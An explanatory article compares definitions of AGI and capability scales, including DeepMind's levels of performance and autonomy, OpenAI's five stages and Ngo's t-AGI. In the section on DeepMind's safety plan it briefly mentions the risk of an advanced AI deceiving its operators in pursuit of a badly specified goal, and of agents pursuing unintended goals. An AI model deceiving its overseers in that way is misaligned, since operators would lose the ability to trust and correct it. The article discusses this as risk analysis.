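# Defining AGI by Levels of Capability, and Whether AGI Requires System 2 Reasoning

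## What people mean by AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence at least as capable as people across most cognitive tasks, such as reading, planning, calculating and writing. Its opposite is narrow AI, which does one kind of job. A pocket calculator, for example, beats every human at arithmetic but can do nothing else. There is no agreed test for AGI. In September 2026, after OpenAI said that AGI might have arrived, *Scientific American* ran George Musser's article *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. Musser observes that by some older definitions AGI is already several years old, while by others today's systems still lack essential faculties.

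The argument centres on language models, which are programs that predict how a text continues. They process text as tokens, short chunks such as a word, part of a word or a comma. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary; the software picks one, appends it and repeats the computation on the longer text. Developers train the model on an enormous body of writing, adjusting its internal numbers until the predictions improve, and then train it further to follow instructions. Predicting words is a broader task than it sounds, because predicting the next word of a chemistry paper takes some knowledge of chemistry. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser that the range of tasks one can give such a model is open-ended.

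### Where the term came from

The first known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper Mark Gubrud wrote for the Fifth Foresight Conference on Molecular Nanotechnology in 1997. Gubrud warned that molecular manufacturing and AGI could set off a new arms race. By AGI he meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, that can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and that could serve in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. His examples range from managing a mine to planning a battle. He added that such systems need not copy the brain or be conscious, as long as they could replace people in this work.

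AI researchers came up with the phrase separately. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Ben Goertzel recalls that he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond, and thought their working title, "Real AI", was too controversial. He emailed friends for ideas, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, suggested Artificial General Intelligence. Goertzel dates this to "2002 or so", while *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper that Legg co-wrote, gives 2001. Neither Goertzel nor Legg knew of Gubrud's paper at the time.

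Goertzel did not love the name "AGI", but he preferred it to "strong AI". Philosophers already used "strong AI" for John Searle's idea of a computer that literally has a mind, and its opposite, "weak AI", seemed to him insulting to the people who built a chess machine as strong as Deep Blue. He also liked that "AGI" echoed the g factor, the general ability that IQ tests are supposed to measure. He conceded that no real system will ever be totally general, so "general" was a matter of degree from the start.

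The book's own definition required some self-understanding and self-control, success at complex problems in a variety of contexts, and the ability to learn to solve problems unknown to the system when its makers built it. People have since separated these requirements.

### Three definitions that still compete

In the best-known definition, which Legg and Goertzel made popular among computer scientists, AGI is a machine that can do the cognitive tasks that people can typically do. This leaves out physical tasks, so the machine doesn't need a robot body. In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) point out that the definition doesn't specify which tasks or which people it means.

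Researchers usually specify the tasks with benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or environments with known desired outcomes, so testers can score what a system does. François Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, credits benchmarks with much of the field's progress because they are easy to repeat and the same for everyone. To specify the people, testers need a human baseline, the performance of a stated group of people on the same tasks. Burnell and colleagues propose a representative sample of adults with at least the equivalent of a high-school education, given the same instructions and tools as the AI. Morris and colleagues would compare a system only with adults who have the skill being tested, so a test of English writing would leave out people who cannot write English.

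Whether a system counts as "human level" can depend on the choice of human baseline. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small games that come without instructions, and it measures how many actions a player needs to finish each level. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, an analysis from September 2026, draws its baseline from about 500 members of the public and uses the median number of actions among those who completed each level. Leaving out people who gave up makes the human side look better. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes the stricter official scoring method, which uses the second-best of ten first-time players. A system could therefore need fewer actions than the median finisher but more than the second-best player, although either baseline could be described as "human level".

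The definition with the most money behind it comes from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Its April 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is more precise than the summary in a news report from that month, The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018), which described the aim as making machines smarter than people. The charter's definition is stricter than the cognitive-task definition in requiring the system to outperform people and to do so with little supervision, but less strict in that it doesn't count abilities nobody pays for.

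Morris and colleagues like the charter definition because it provides a measure of performance without specifying how the system must work. But they object that some of what people mean by intelligence, such as artistic creativity or emotional intelligence, may have no clear price, although it can show up indirectly in the sale of a novel or the career of a good manager. They also object that a system produces economic value only once somebody uses it. A machine might be able to do most jobs but do none of them because the law forbids it or customers refuse it. Another difficulty is that prices change. Once software does a task for pennies, the task soon stops being economically valuable work, and the charter doesn't say which date's prices to use.

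OpenAI has not kept to one wording either. Its *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses the phrase "generally smarter than humans" and does not mention work. Sam Altman's *Our principles* (2026) repeats the company's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity but does not define AGI.

Chollet thinks that counting skills is a mistake. With unlimited training data, or enough knowledge built in by hand, developers can make a system as skilled as they like at a given task, so its skill is weak evidence of how it would handle a task nobody had prepared it for. He gives the example of chess. No one is born knowing how to play, so a person who plays well must have learned, and we are right to take the skill as a sign of a general ability to learn. In a chess program, the same skill reflects the programmers' intelligence rather than a general ability to learn.

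He therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over a range of tasks, taking into account what it knew beforehand, how much experience it needed and how far the tasks differed from anything it had met. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) expresses this as the speed at which a system acquires skills divided by the experience, knowledge and built-in structure it needs. If two systems start with the same knowledge and reach the same standard at a new game in the same time, but one needs ten rounds and the other a thousand, the one that needs ten is more intelligent. AGI is then a point on that scale, which ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* sets at matching the learning efficiency of humans.

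The weakness of the learning definition is in deciding what experience to count. Experience inside a test is easy to count. In ARC Prize's analysis, OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra, in a set-up that preserved its reasoning between turns, used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of the levels of ARC-AGI-3. By that count, it learned the games more efficiently than people do. But the count leaves out everything the model took in during training, and Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not have to take in the whole internet first. ARC Prize had a different reason for not calling the result AGI: the games, unlike the world, have fixed rules and closed-ended goals.

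### One system, different verdicts

Suppose a company builds a system called Ledger. Ledger does many jobs better than the people who hold them, including accounting, programming, translation and dispatching, and these jobs together account for 60% of all wages. It runs for weeks without supervision but learns nothing on the job. If someone teaches it a newly invented card game, it plays as badly after two hundred hands as it did in the first, while a twelve-year-old plays decently after ten. When tax law changes, the company's engineers train a new version and swap it in overnight.

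Under OpenAI's charter, Ledger is AGI, because it outperforms people at most paid work and employers do not care that its learning happens in the company's laboratory. Under Chollet's definition, it is far from AGI because the engineers there supplied all of its skills. Under the cognitive-task definition, the result depends on what the examiner tests. If the examiner draws a thousand tasks from school and professional exams, Ledger will score above the typical adult on almost all of them. But an examiner who follows Burnell and colleagues, who count learning among ten faculties that a general system needs, will find a serious weakness and not call Ledger AGI.

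Everyone in this story agrees on every fact about Ledger, so further testing would not settle their disagreement. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, argues that the real dispute is similar, because the rival definitions measure different quantities. The paper uses evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test, under several families of definition, the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Only a definition based on performance supported the claim. Definitions based on learning efficiency and on a full profile of mental abilities did not, and the economic definition was inconclusive without data on how much labour AI had replaced. Aguilera Briones chose and scored the definitions alone, and the systems have improved a great deal since, so the tally deserves little weight. Neither problem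 undermines the paper's diagnosis, because the definitions would still measure different things even though better systems may satisfy more of them.

### A threshold or a series of levels

AGI can be defined as a threshold that a system crosses or as a series of levels that it climbs. OpenAI's charter uses a threshold. Morris and colleagues prefer levels, modeled on the levels of driving automation that regulators and carmakers use. The learning definition allows both. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* treats general intelligence as a scale rather than a yes-or-no property, while ARC Prize sets a threshold on that scale at human efficiency. Any continuous measure allows a threshold, so the dispute is over whether the threshold is the useful part.

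Levels need cut-offs, which are usually expressed as percentiles. A system is at the 90th percentile of a group if it outperforms 90% of the people in it. A percentile is meaningful only if the group is specified. A program that translates Portuguese into Finnish passably would be near the 99th percentile of adults in Chicago, few of whom could attempt the task, but might be at the 20th among professional translators.

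Levels can also be misread as evenly spaced. Like finishing places in a race, they give an order but not the distances between them, so they can't be meaningfully subtracted or averaged the way metres can. Morris and colleagues set cut-offs at the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles. The first step spans 40 percentile points and the next spans 9, but if abilities follow a bell curve, the same steps are about 1.3 and 1.0 standard deviations (the usual unit of spread), which are much closer in size. Neither measure describes how hard it is to get a system from one level to the next.

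Scores that look like plain percentages can mislead in the same way. On ARC-AGI-3, as The Decoder explains, a level's score is the number of human actions divided by the number of AI actions, squared and capped at 100%. If the human needs 10 actions, halving the AI's actions from 100 to 50 raises its score from 1% to 4%, while halving them from 20 to 10 raises it from 25% to 100%. A system that improves at a steady rate can therefore seem to make no progress for a year and then improve suddenly.

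### What a system does, or how it does it

The other question is whether to define AGI only by what a system can do, or also by how it does it. Morris and colleagues argue for defining it by capabilities alone, so an AGI need not be conscious, or think or understand as humans do. They reason that testers can measure a machine's behavior, that this behavior is what affects people, and that scientists have no agreed method for detecting consciousness in a machine. Gubrud took the same position in 1997, as do Burnell and colleagues.

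Chollet fits neither camp neatly. He does not require any particular mechanism, but he cares how a skill was acquired. Skill at chess, for example, is evidence of general intelligence in a person but very weak evidence of it in a program. Definitions based only on capabilities leave this out, which is a weakness because nobody can test a system on every task. Any claim of generality therefore covers tasks that were not tested, and knowing something about how the system got its results helps in judging how far to trust it on those tasks.

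Some researchers go further and hold that AGI requires System 2 thinking. Psychologists use this term for slow, deliberate thinking, which draws on working memory, the small store of things a person can hold in mind at once. They call fast, automatic thinking System 1. Recognising a friend's face is System 1, and splitting a restaurant bill seven ways in one's head is System 2. Requiring System 2 could mean that a system must solve the problems that people can solve only by slow thinking, or that it must itself think slowly. A program that reached every such answer in a single fast step would meet only the first requirement.

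## Google DeepMind's levels of performance and generality

Google DeepMind developed the best-known capability ladder, an ordered set of levels for sorting AI systems by what they can do. Morris and colleagues published it in 2023, hoping to give people a common language for comparing AI systems and judging their risks. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues then argued for it in *Position* (2024) at the International Conference on Machine Learning. They revised the text in September 2025 and renamed one level.

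Google DeepMind's framework rates a system on performance, which is how well it does a task compared with people, and generality, which is the range of tasks it can do at a given standard. A chess program has very high performance and almost no generality. A chatbot that will discuss anything but gets much of it wrong is rated high on generality and low on performance.

### Six principles

Morris and colleagues began with nine existing definitions of AGI or similar concepts, and drew from them six principles they think any definition should satisfy.

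The first principle is to define AGI by capabilities, not processes. The DeepMind researchers arrive at it partly through Alan Turing's 1950 test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In their view, the test often shows how easy it is to fool people, and modern language models already pass some versions of it. But they keep Turing's central idea of looking at what a machine can do instead of asking whether it can think. They add in a footnote that research into the inner workings of models may one day produce measures of process, which future definitions could use. So the principle depends partly on what testers can measure today.

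A definition should also cover both generality and performance. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that the best language models were already AGI because they could handle a huge range of topics and languages and learn a task from a few examples. Morris and colleagues reply that a model's range is not yet valuable enough if it writes code or does mathematics but isn't reliably correct.

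The DeepMind researchers limit the tasks to cognitive and metacognitive ones. Metacognition is the management of one's own thinking, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help. They call it a key prerequisite for generality, since no developer can prepare a system for every use in advance. Physical skill adds to a system's generality, but AGI doesn't require it. They concede that a system may need a body to acquire some kinds of knowledge about the world, so a body could be part of one route to AGI even though it isn't part of the definition.

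Two more principles concern testing. "Potential, not deployment" means that what a system can do counts even if nobody uses it. "Ecological validity", a psychologist's term for how closely a test resembles real life, means that testers should choose tasks that people value, even if a computer can't mark them. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed a test in which an AI system gets $100,000 and has several months to turn it into $1 million. Morris and colleagues see some merit in this test because it is a complex real-world task, but they worry about giving a machine profit as its only target.

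These two principles can conflict. Morris and colleagues rate DALL-E 2, an image generator from 2022, as Expert in theory but perhaps only Competent in practice, because most users could not write the instructions that produced its best pictures. They conclude that benchmarks should approximate performance in real use. But testers could assign the same model to different levels depending on whether they recruit skilled instruction-writers to measure its potential or ordinary users to measure its performance in real use.

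The last principle is to describe the path to AGI instead of a single endpoint. The authors want each level to have its own tests, known risks and changes in how people work with AI. They also think levels allow rival definitions to coexist. The claim by Agüera y Arcas and Norvig fits Level 1, and Legg's cognitive-task definition fits Level 2. OpenAI's charter is closer to Level 4, though this is debatable because outperforming people at most paid work does not obviously mean outperforming 99% of them.

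### The levels

Morris and colleagues set a standard of performance for each level and apply it separately to narrow and general systems. Narrow systems handle a clearly defined task or set of tasks, while general systems handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The table below lists the standards and some of the paper's examples.

| Level | Standard | Narrow examples | General examples |
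|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, which farms out small tasks to people |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, a simple rule-based program from 1971 | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None yet |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None yet |
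| 4: Exceptional ("Virtuoso" until 2025) | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue (chess), AlphaGo (Go) | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold (protein shapes), Stockfish (chess) | None yet; this would be artificial superintelligence |

A general system's level is the highest one it meets or exceeds on most cognitive tasks, so a Competent AGI may be Expert or even Superhuman at a few of them.

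Level 1, Emerging, compares a system with unskilled people, while every higher level compares it with adults who have the skill. Level 1 therefore covers a wide range, from slightly better than an unskilled person to just below the median skilled adult. A program that translates Portuguese into Finnish at the 20th percentile of professional translators is far better than someone who knows neither language, but it is still Emerging, as is a program that barely outperforms an unskilled person. In 2023, every general AI system was at Level 1.

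*Levels of AGI* doesn't always follow its own rule of comparing systems with skilled adults. It rates DALL-E 2 as Expert because the model's pictures are better than most people could draw. If the comparison were only with people who can draw, the rating might well be lower.

Level 5 poses a different difficulty, because no sample of people can prove that a system beats everyone. A chess program can be tested against the champion, but few jobs have one. Burnell and colleagues note that in their own tests, too, it is hard to put a margin of error on the best score in a sample. Morris and colleagues also count abilities that people lack, such as decoding thoughts from brain signals or communicating with animals. Percentiles can't measure performance on these tasks because all humans score zero.

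### Where the authors placed real systems

In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged that the leading language models were Competent at some tasks, such as short essays and simple coding, but only Emerging at most others, including mathematics and getting facts right. They therefore rated the models "Emerging AGI" overall. They call these ratings approximate and say that rating models unambiguously would require a standard benchmark.

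These placements are now out of date, because the 2025 revision kept the same examples and the general column still stops at the chatbots of 2023. Neither Morris and colleagues nor DeepMind appears to have published a level for any specific model released since then. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) comes closest, remarking that the systems of about 2024 were still only Emerging on the account of Morris and colleagues. Gabriel works at DeepMind but did not help write the levels.

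More recent statements from DeepMind put AGI in the future but don't use the levels. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include Legg and Allan Dafoe, who both worked on the levels, treats human-level AGI as a future milestone. In September 2026, the company said that AGI was close, according to Constantin's *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (2026). Legg thought it too early to declare AGI, put the chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028 at 50%, and doubted that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra met even OpenAI's definition, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), a Chinese summary of a *Financial Times* article from the same week.

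Legg's denial that GPT-6 Astra is AGI doesn't establish that he would put it below Level 2, which he and his co-authors had called the best match for many definitions of AGI. According to 凤凰网科技, DeepMind now defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human brain, while Level 2 only requires a system to handle most cognitive tasks. A system could therefore satisfy Level 2 and still lack one human ability.

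### A worked example

Suppose testers compare a system with skilled adults on ten tasks, and it scores at the 95th, 92nd, 90th, 75th, 60th, 55th, 52nd, 40th, 30th and 20th percentiles. It reaches the 50th percentile on seven tasks, the 90th on three and the 99th on none.

If "most" means more than half, the system must score at or above the 50th percentile on at least six of the ten tasks. It does so on seven, so it is a Competent AGI, the level that Morris and colleagues think may bring rapid social change. If "most" means 90%, it must do so on nine. Its ninth-best score is only at the 30th percentile, so the same results make it an Emerging AGI, the level of ChatGPT in 2023.

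The general method is to sort the scores from best to worst and find the lowest one needed to reach the required share of tasks. That score determines the level. If "most" means more than half, the deciding score is the sixth, at the 55th percentile. If it means 70%, the deciding score is at the 52nd percentile, and if it means 80%, it is at the 40th, so the system drops from Competent to Emerging somewhere between 70% and 80%. The other scores don't affect the level as long as they stay on the same side of the deciding one. For example, the level would not change if the system's best score rose from the 95th percentile to the 99.9th.

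Morris and colleagues call the share of tasks a system must pass to earn a level an open research question. They hesitate to adopt a rule such as 90%, but they expect the right figure to be very high, though probably short of 100% because individual people are uneven too and we still call them generally intelligent. By that standard, the example system is probably only Emerging. However, they also write that a system can earn a level by passing the majority of the tasks, which the example system does. They add that a tester can refuse a system a level by identifying tasks that people can typically do and the system can't do adequately. The example system's three weak scores could be enough for that.

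### The missing task list

The framework has no list of tasks, so whoever writes one can change the result. Suppose that, of the ten tasks in the example, the one on which the system scores at the 20th percentile is learning unfamiliar games. If a tester replaces it with five separate games on which the system does equally badly, the system reaches the 50th percentile on only seven of fourteen tasks. That is exactly half, so it is no longer Competent even under the loosest rule. If the tester instead splits programming, the system's best task, into 21 programming languages, the system passes 27 of 30 tasks, or 90%, and is Competent under the strict rule.

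Morris and colleagues deliberately left out the list of tasks because they consider the choice too complex for one team and want people from many organizations and disciplines to take part. They say the list should cover abilities including language, mathematics, spatial reasoning, social skills, creativity and the ability to learn. They also want some tasks to be open-ended, even if those tasks need human judges. Because nobody can list everything a general system might do, they propose a living benchmark, with an agreed way of adding tasks. Once a system has passed most of it, including newly added tasks, they expect any undiscovered failures to be too unusual to matter in practice.

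Adding new tasks is a good defence against developers who train their models for the test, but someone still has to decide how to weight the tasks, such as whether programming counts as one or twenty-one. On a living benchmark, a system's level also depends on when it is tested. A system rated Competent in March could be rated Emerging in June because the testers added tasks in May. Aguilera Briones grants that a series of levels makes it harder to move the goalposts than a single threshold does, but finds no set procedure for revising the levels or the benchmark, and notes that both remain linked to DeepMind, which has its own models to rate.

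Morris and colleagues also leave open whether a system must be able to do certain tasks to count as general. The answer affects how to classify Ledger, the imaginary system that does many jobs well but learns nothing from them. If a general system must be able to learn, as their principles suggest, Ledger is a narrow system, like Grammarly. Otherwise, learning is just one task among many, and Ledger is at least a Competent AGI.

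Ledger also doesn't fit well in either of the framework's two columns. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticized the framework for treating generality as either narrow or general. They proposed five degrees of generality, based on how many tasks a system masters and how varied those tasks are. This scale still requires someone to count the tasks, but it could place a system like Ledger between the two extremes.

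### Who sits the test

Even if everyone agreed on the tasks and the share, the percentiles would depend on the comparison group. It is not always clear which adults have the relevant skill. For chess, the group might include everyone who knows the rules or only tournament players. In the worked example, a slightly stricter standard for who counts as skilled could push the scores at the 55th and 52nd percentiles below the 50th. The system would then pass only five of the ten tasks and would no longer be Competent under any reading of "most".

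Small samples have a similar effect. With 50 people in the group, chance typically shifts an estimate near the middle by about seven percentile points, so a system that scores at the 52nd percentile could easily belong at the 45th. Level 4 requires far more people, because a sample of 100 contains, on average, only one person above the 99th percentile, and the rating could depend on how well that person performed that day.

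Testers must also decide which tools the people being compared with the AI may use. Morris and colleagues leave this open but suggest following real life. To judge whether a self-driving car is safe enough, they would compare it with a driver who has modern safety aids, because that is the realistic alternative. This approach could raise the human standard as AI tools spread. A programmer performs better with an AI assistant, so a model could drop to a lower level even if its own performance stayed the same.

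Burnell and colleagues, who call the levels a first step, avoid the problem of defining skilled adults with their representative sample.

### Jagged profiles

The system in the worked example has a jagged profile, meaning that it is far above people at some tasks and below them at others, but its level doesn't show this. A system that scored at the 52nd percentile on all ten tasks would be Competent under any rule. The jagged system is only Emerging under the 90% rule, although it does better on six of the tasks and equally well on a seventh. An employer who needed one of those six tasks done would get the worse system by choosing the one with the higher level.

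The problem is worst for anyone using levels to judge how far away AGI is. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that a system that outperforms people in 80% of domains may be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what is in the other 20%. Requiring expert performance on all tasks would give AGI a coherent definition, but it wouldn't make progress toward it any easier to judge.

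In 2023, Morris and colleagues warned that the order in which a system gains its abilities could affect safety, for instance if it became strong in chemical engineering before ethical reasoning. They proposed that developers describe each model's mix of performance levels in the documents they publish with it.

In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) proposed a way to measure jaggedness. For each task, they subtract the human average from the model's score and divide by the human standard deviation. This z-score is the number of standard deviations by which the model is above or below the human average. They cap it at 3 in either direction so that one extreme strength does not dominate the result. The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of the z-scores across all tasks.

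The method was applied to two tasks. On a mathematics competition, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.20 against a human average of 6.24 with a standard deviation of 3.5, for a z-score of 1.99. On visual puzzles, it scored 41% against a human average of 64.2%, for a z-score of −1.02. Its jaggedness index was 1.50. The later Gemini 3 Pro had z-scores of 2.29 and 0.47, so its index fell to 0.91, mostly because its puzzle score rose above the human average. These numbers are meant only as an illustration, and two tasks are far too few to describe a model. The question of which people to compare models with also remains, because the mathematics baseline comes from experts and the puzzle baseline from ordinary people.

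The jaggedness index can't replace a level, because a system that is equally bad at everything scores 0, the same as one that is equally brilliant at everything. If abilities follow a bell curve, the example system has an index of about 0.8 and the dull system 0. If the index were reported with the level, the employer would at least know to look at the individual scores.

### Levels of autonomy

How much a system can do is different from how much people let it do on its own, so Morris and colleagues use a separate scale for autonomy. It has six levels, and for each they estimate how capable an AI system would have to be for that way of working to succeed and become widely used. Confusingly, "Expert" is Level 3 for performance but Level 4 for autonomy.

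| Autonomy level | Division of work | AI likely to make it workable |
|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | The person does everything | None |
| 1: Tool | The person controls the task and automates routine parts | Competent narrow AI |
| 2: Consultant | The AI does substantial work, but only on request | Expert narrow AI or Emerging AGI |
| 3: Collaborator | The person and the AI work as equals | Expert narrow AI or Competent AGI |
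| 4: Expert | The AI leads, and the person guides it or does parts of the task | Expert AGI |
| 5: Agent | The AI works on its own | Exceptional AGI or superintelligence |

"Levels of AGI" says that greater capability "unlocks" higher levels of autonomy, meaning that it makes them practical but does not oblige anyone to use them. Designers and users may have good reasons to choose less autonomy than the system could handle. For example, a driving instructor will want a car that the pupil has to drive, however good self-driving cars become. The same model can also work at several levels of autonomy in one office. It might check the spelling in one contract, summarize another on request and negotiate a third by itself.

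Morris and colleagues think capability alone is not enough for judging risk. For a system used as a tool, they list dangers such as people losing skills. For a consultant, they add too much trust in its answers. For an agent, they list the concentration of power and misalignment, meaning that the AI pursues goals its makers did not intend. Moving the same model from consultant to agent therefore changes the dangers.

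In 2023 the Google DeepMind researchers listed autonomous personal assistants as not yet unlocked and expected full autonomy to need Exceptional AGI. Full autonomy has partly arrived sooner. Genewein and colleagues, who still place human-level AGI in the future, mention an AI run in 2026 that autonomously found and confirmed nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system and drafted patches for them. The framework allows for this, because the researchers expected general systems to be uneven and to earn more autonomy on the tasks they do best. But this unevenness also makes a system's overall level a poor guide to how much autonomy people will give it on a particular task, and its score on that task a better one.

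### "Exceptional AGI" in DeepMind's safety plan

Morris and colleagues also linked the levels of capability to risks. Below Expert AGI, they expected most harm to come from what people do with AI. They expected Expert AGI to make fewer mistakes but cause more job losses. They thought the most extreme dangers, such as an AI deceiving its operators in pursuit of a badly specified goal, were most likely to emerge at Levels 4 and 5.

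DeepMind has used Level 4 in its own planning. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out how the company plans to prevent AI from causing severe harm to humanity. Shah and colleagues renamed the level from "Virtuoso" to "Exceptional" because they thought the new name was more descriptive, and Morris and colleagues, who defined the levels, adopted it. The plan considers AI that matches the 99th percentile of skilled adults on "a wide range of non-physical tasks", which, like "most", doesn't specify the required share of tasks.

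The plan extends roughly to this level. It covers chatbots, agents, and AI systems that do AI research much as human researchers do, but leaves superintelligence for later. Shah and colleagues think superintelligence can wait because they don't expect large, sudden jumps in capability as long as computing power and research effort grow gradually. But they accept that AI could speed up research so much that there would be very little time to react.

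Reaching Level 4 does not trigger any safeguards. Shah and colleagues say that different harms depend on different capabilities, so they can't name one level at which the risks begin, and they call their choice of Level 4 illustrative. To decide when a model needs protection against misuse, DeepMind tests for particular dangerous capabilities, such as skill at cyberattacks. That is a better method than relying on the overall level, which can miss a dangerous skill. The example system would be rated Emerging under the 90% rule even if its task at the 95th percentile were breaking into computer networks.

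Whether the plan covers Exceptional AGI also depends on which tasks are compulsory. The general column includes learning new skills, so an Exceptional AGI should presumably learn better than 99% of skilled adults. Yet Shah and colleagues exclude systems that learn so well while working that they form new concepts, although they note that humans can do this. They excluded such systems because AI in 2025 was still weak at that kind of learning, and they urged developers to keep watching for improvement. GPT-6 Astra's 2026 results on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 are the kind of evidence they meant. The plan covers Exceptional AGI only if a system can reach that level without being exceptional at learning.

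## Levels defined by role or length of task

Levels of AI capability can be defined by role or task length instead of percentiles. OpenAI has sorted AI systems by the role they could fill, from conversation partner to whole organization. Other researchers sort them by the length of the tasks they can handle, measured by how long a person would need.

### OpenAI's five stages

In July 2024, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had shown its staff a five-stage scale for tracking progress toward AGI. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* lists the stages from a company document.

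| Stage | What the AI can do |
|---|---|
| 1: Chatbots | Converse in ordinary language |
| 2: Reasoners | Solve problems at a human level |
| 3: Agents | Take actions |
| 4: Innovators | Aid in invention |
| 5: Organizations | Do the work of an organization |

Stage 2, the Reasoner, has the most detailed description. *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress* (Goldman, 2024) describes a Reasoner as a system that does basic problem-solving as well as a person with a doctorate who has no tools. OpenAI's leaders told staff that the company was at stage 1 but close to stage 2. According to The Decoder, they also showed a model based on GPT-4 with some new abilities that came close to human-like thinking.

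OpenAI's recent accounts of its progress use other measures. The company says it is making strong progress toward an AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* That sounds like stage 4, but OpenAI gives it a date instead of a stage number. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* gave success rates for the company's agents by task length and kind of work.

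### Whether each stage needs the one before

Numbering the stages implies that each builds on the last, which is partly true of stages 2 and 3. Software that books a trip has to work out what to do when the flight is full, and developers now build most agents on reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. But a system can act without doctorate-level reasoning. OpenAI still placed its systems at stage 1 in mid-2024, yet GPT-4, released in 2023, could already complete some short tasks. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimates that the first version of GPT-4 could complete about half of the software tasks that take a skilled person three and a half minutes.

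The order of the upper stages is even less logical. The imaginary system Ledger, which learns nothing on the job, might run a freight company without inventing anything, which would put it at stage 5 but not stage 4. A system that only wrote mathematical proofs could be an Innovator without being an Agent.

The order might still work as a forecast, but events in 2026 count against that too. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that in November, Anthropic's model Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Routine work was going less well. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that between August and October, OpenAI's agents succeeded at 69% of communication tasks and 58% of analytical ones.

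Those systems came from different companies, but a single model can be just as uneven. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz finds that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great trouble working out what the user wants.

A likely reason is that a computer can check a proof. Developers improve models through reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever succeeded. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains that this method has driven progress in coding and mathematics but is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis originally ran to 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language that lets software check every step. No program can check in the same way whether an email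 will calm an angry customer. How easily a computer can check a task therefore seems to predict what AI will do next better than the role the task belongs to.

OpenAI could reply that agents arrived well before November 2026, so the order held. Whether they had arrived by then depends on how reliable an agent has to be, and the scale has no figure for reliability.

### What counts as reaching a stage

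None of the five descriptions includes a test for whether a system meets it. According to OpenAI's own figures for 2026, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing code for the systems that serve models to users. One judge could place these agents at stage 3 because they take actions, while another could disagree because they usually fail at two of the three jobs. "Aid in invention" is even vaguer, since it could describe a spreadsheet that an engineer uses. Axios objects that "human-level problem solving" may be as hard to specify as AGI itself.

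AGI is also missing from the list, as Goldman points out, so it is unclear whether OpenAI would announce it at stage 4, stage 5 or a later stage. The Decoder equates stage 5 with the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter, a system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. The match is doubtful because a system could outperform people at most individual jobs and still be unable to coordinate a company, or could run a small company while being worse than people at most jobs.

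Another objection is that the upper stages describe superintelligence, even though OpenAI presented the scale as a path to AGI. No individual can do all the work of a carmaker, so a system that can is more capable than any one person. Such a system would fit what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls collective superintelligence, in which many smaller minds together far outperform any single one. Stage 4 might also describe superintelligence if it requires inventions that people could not have made.

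The objection is right about large organizations, but a two-person bakery is also an organization. Even a carmaker's work might not need a superhuman mind if a hundred thousand copies of a human-level system shared it the way employees do. So stage 5 could be human level or far beyond it, depending on the organization's size and whether one judges each copy or all of them together.

### Ngo's t-AGI

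Defining levels by task length gives them a unit of measurement, which roles lack. In *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023), Richard Ngo calls a system a "t-AGI" if it outperforms most experts at most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t for each task.

| Time the expert gets | Tasks |
|---|---|
| 1 second | Recognizing an object, answering a trivia question |
| 1 minute | Looking up a fact, answering questions about a short text |
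| 1 hour | Sitting an exam, diagnosing a patient, learning the rules of a new game |
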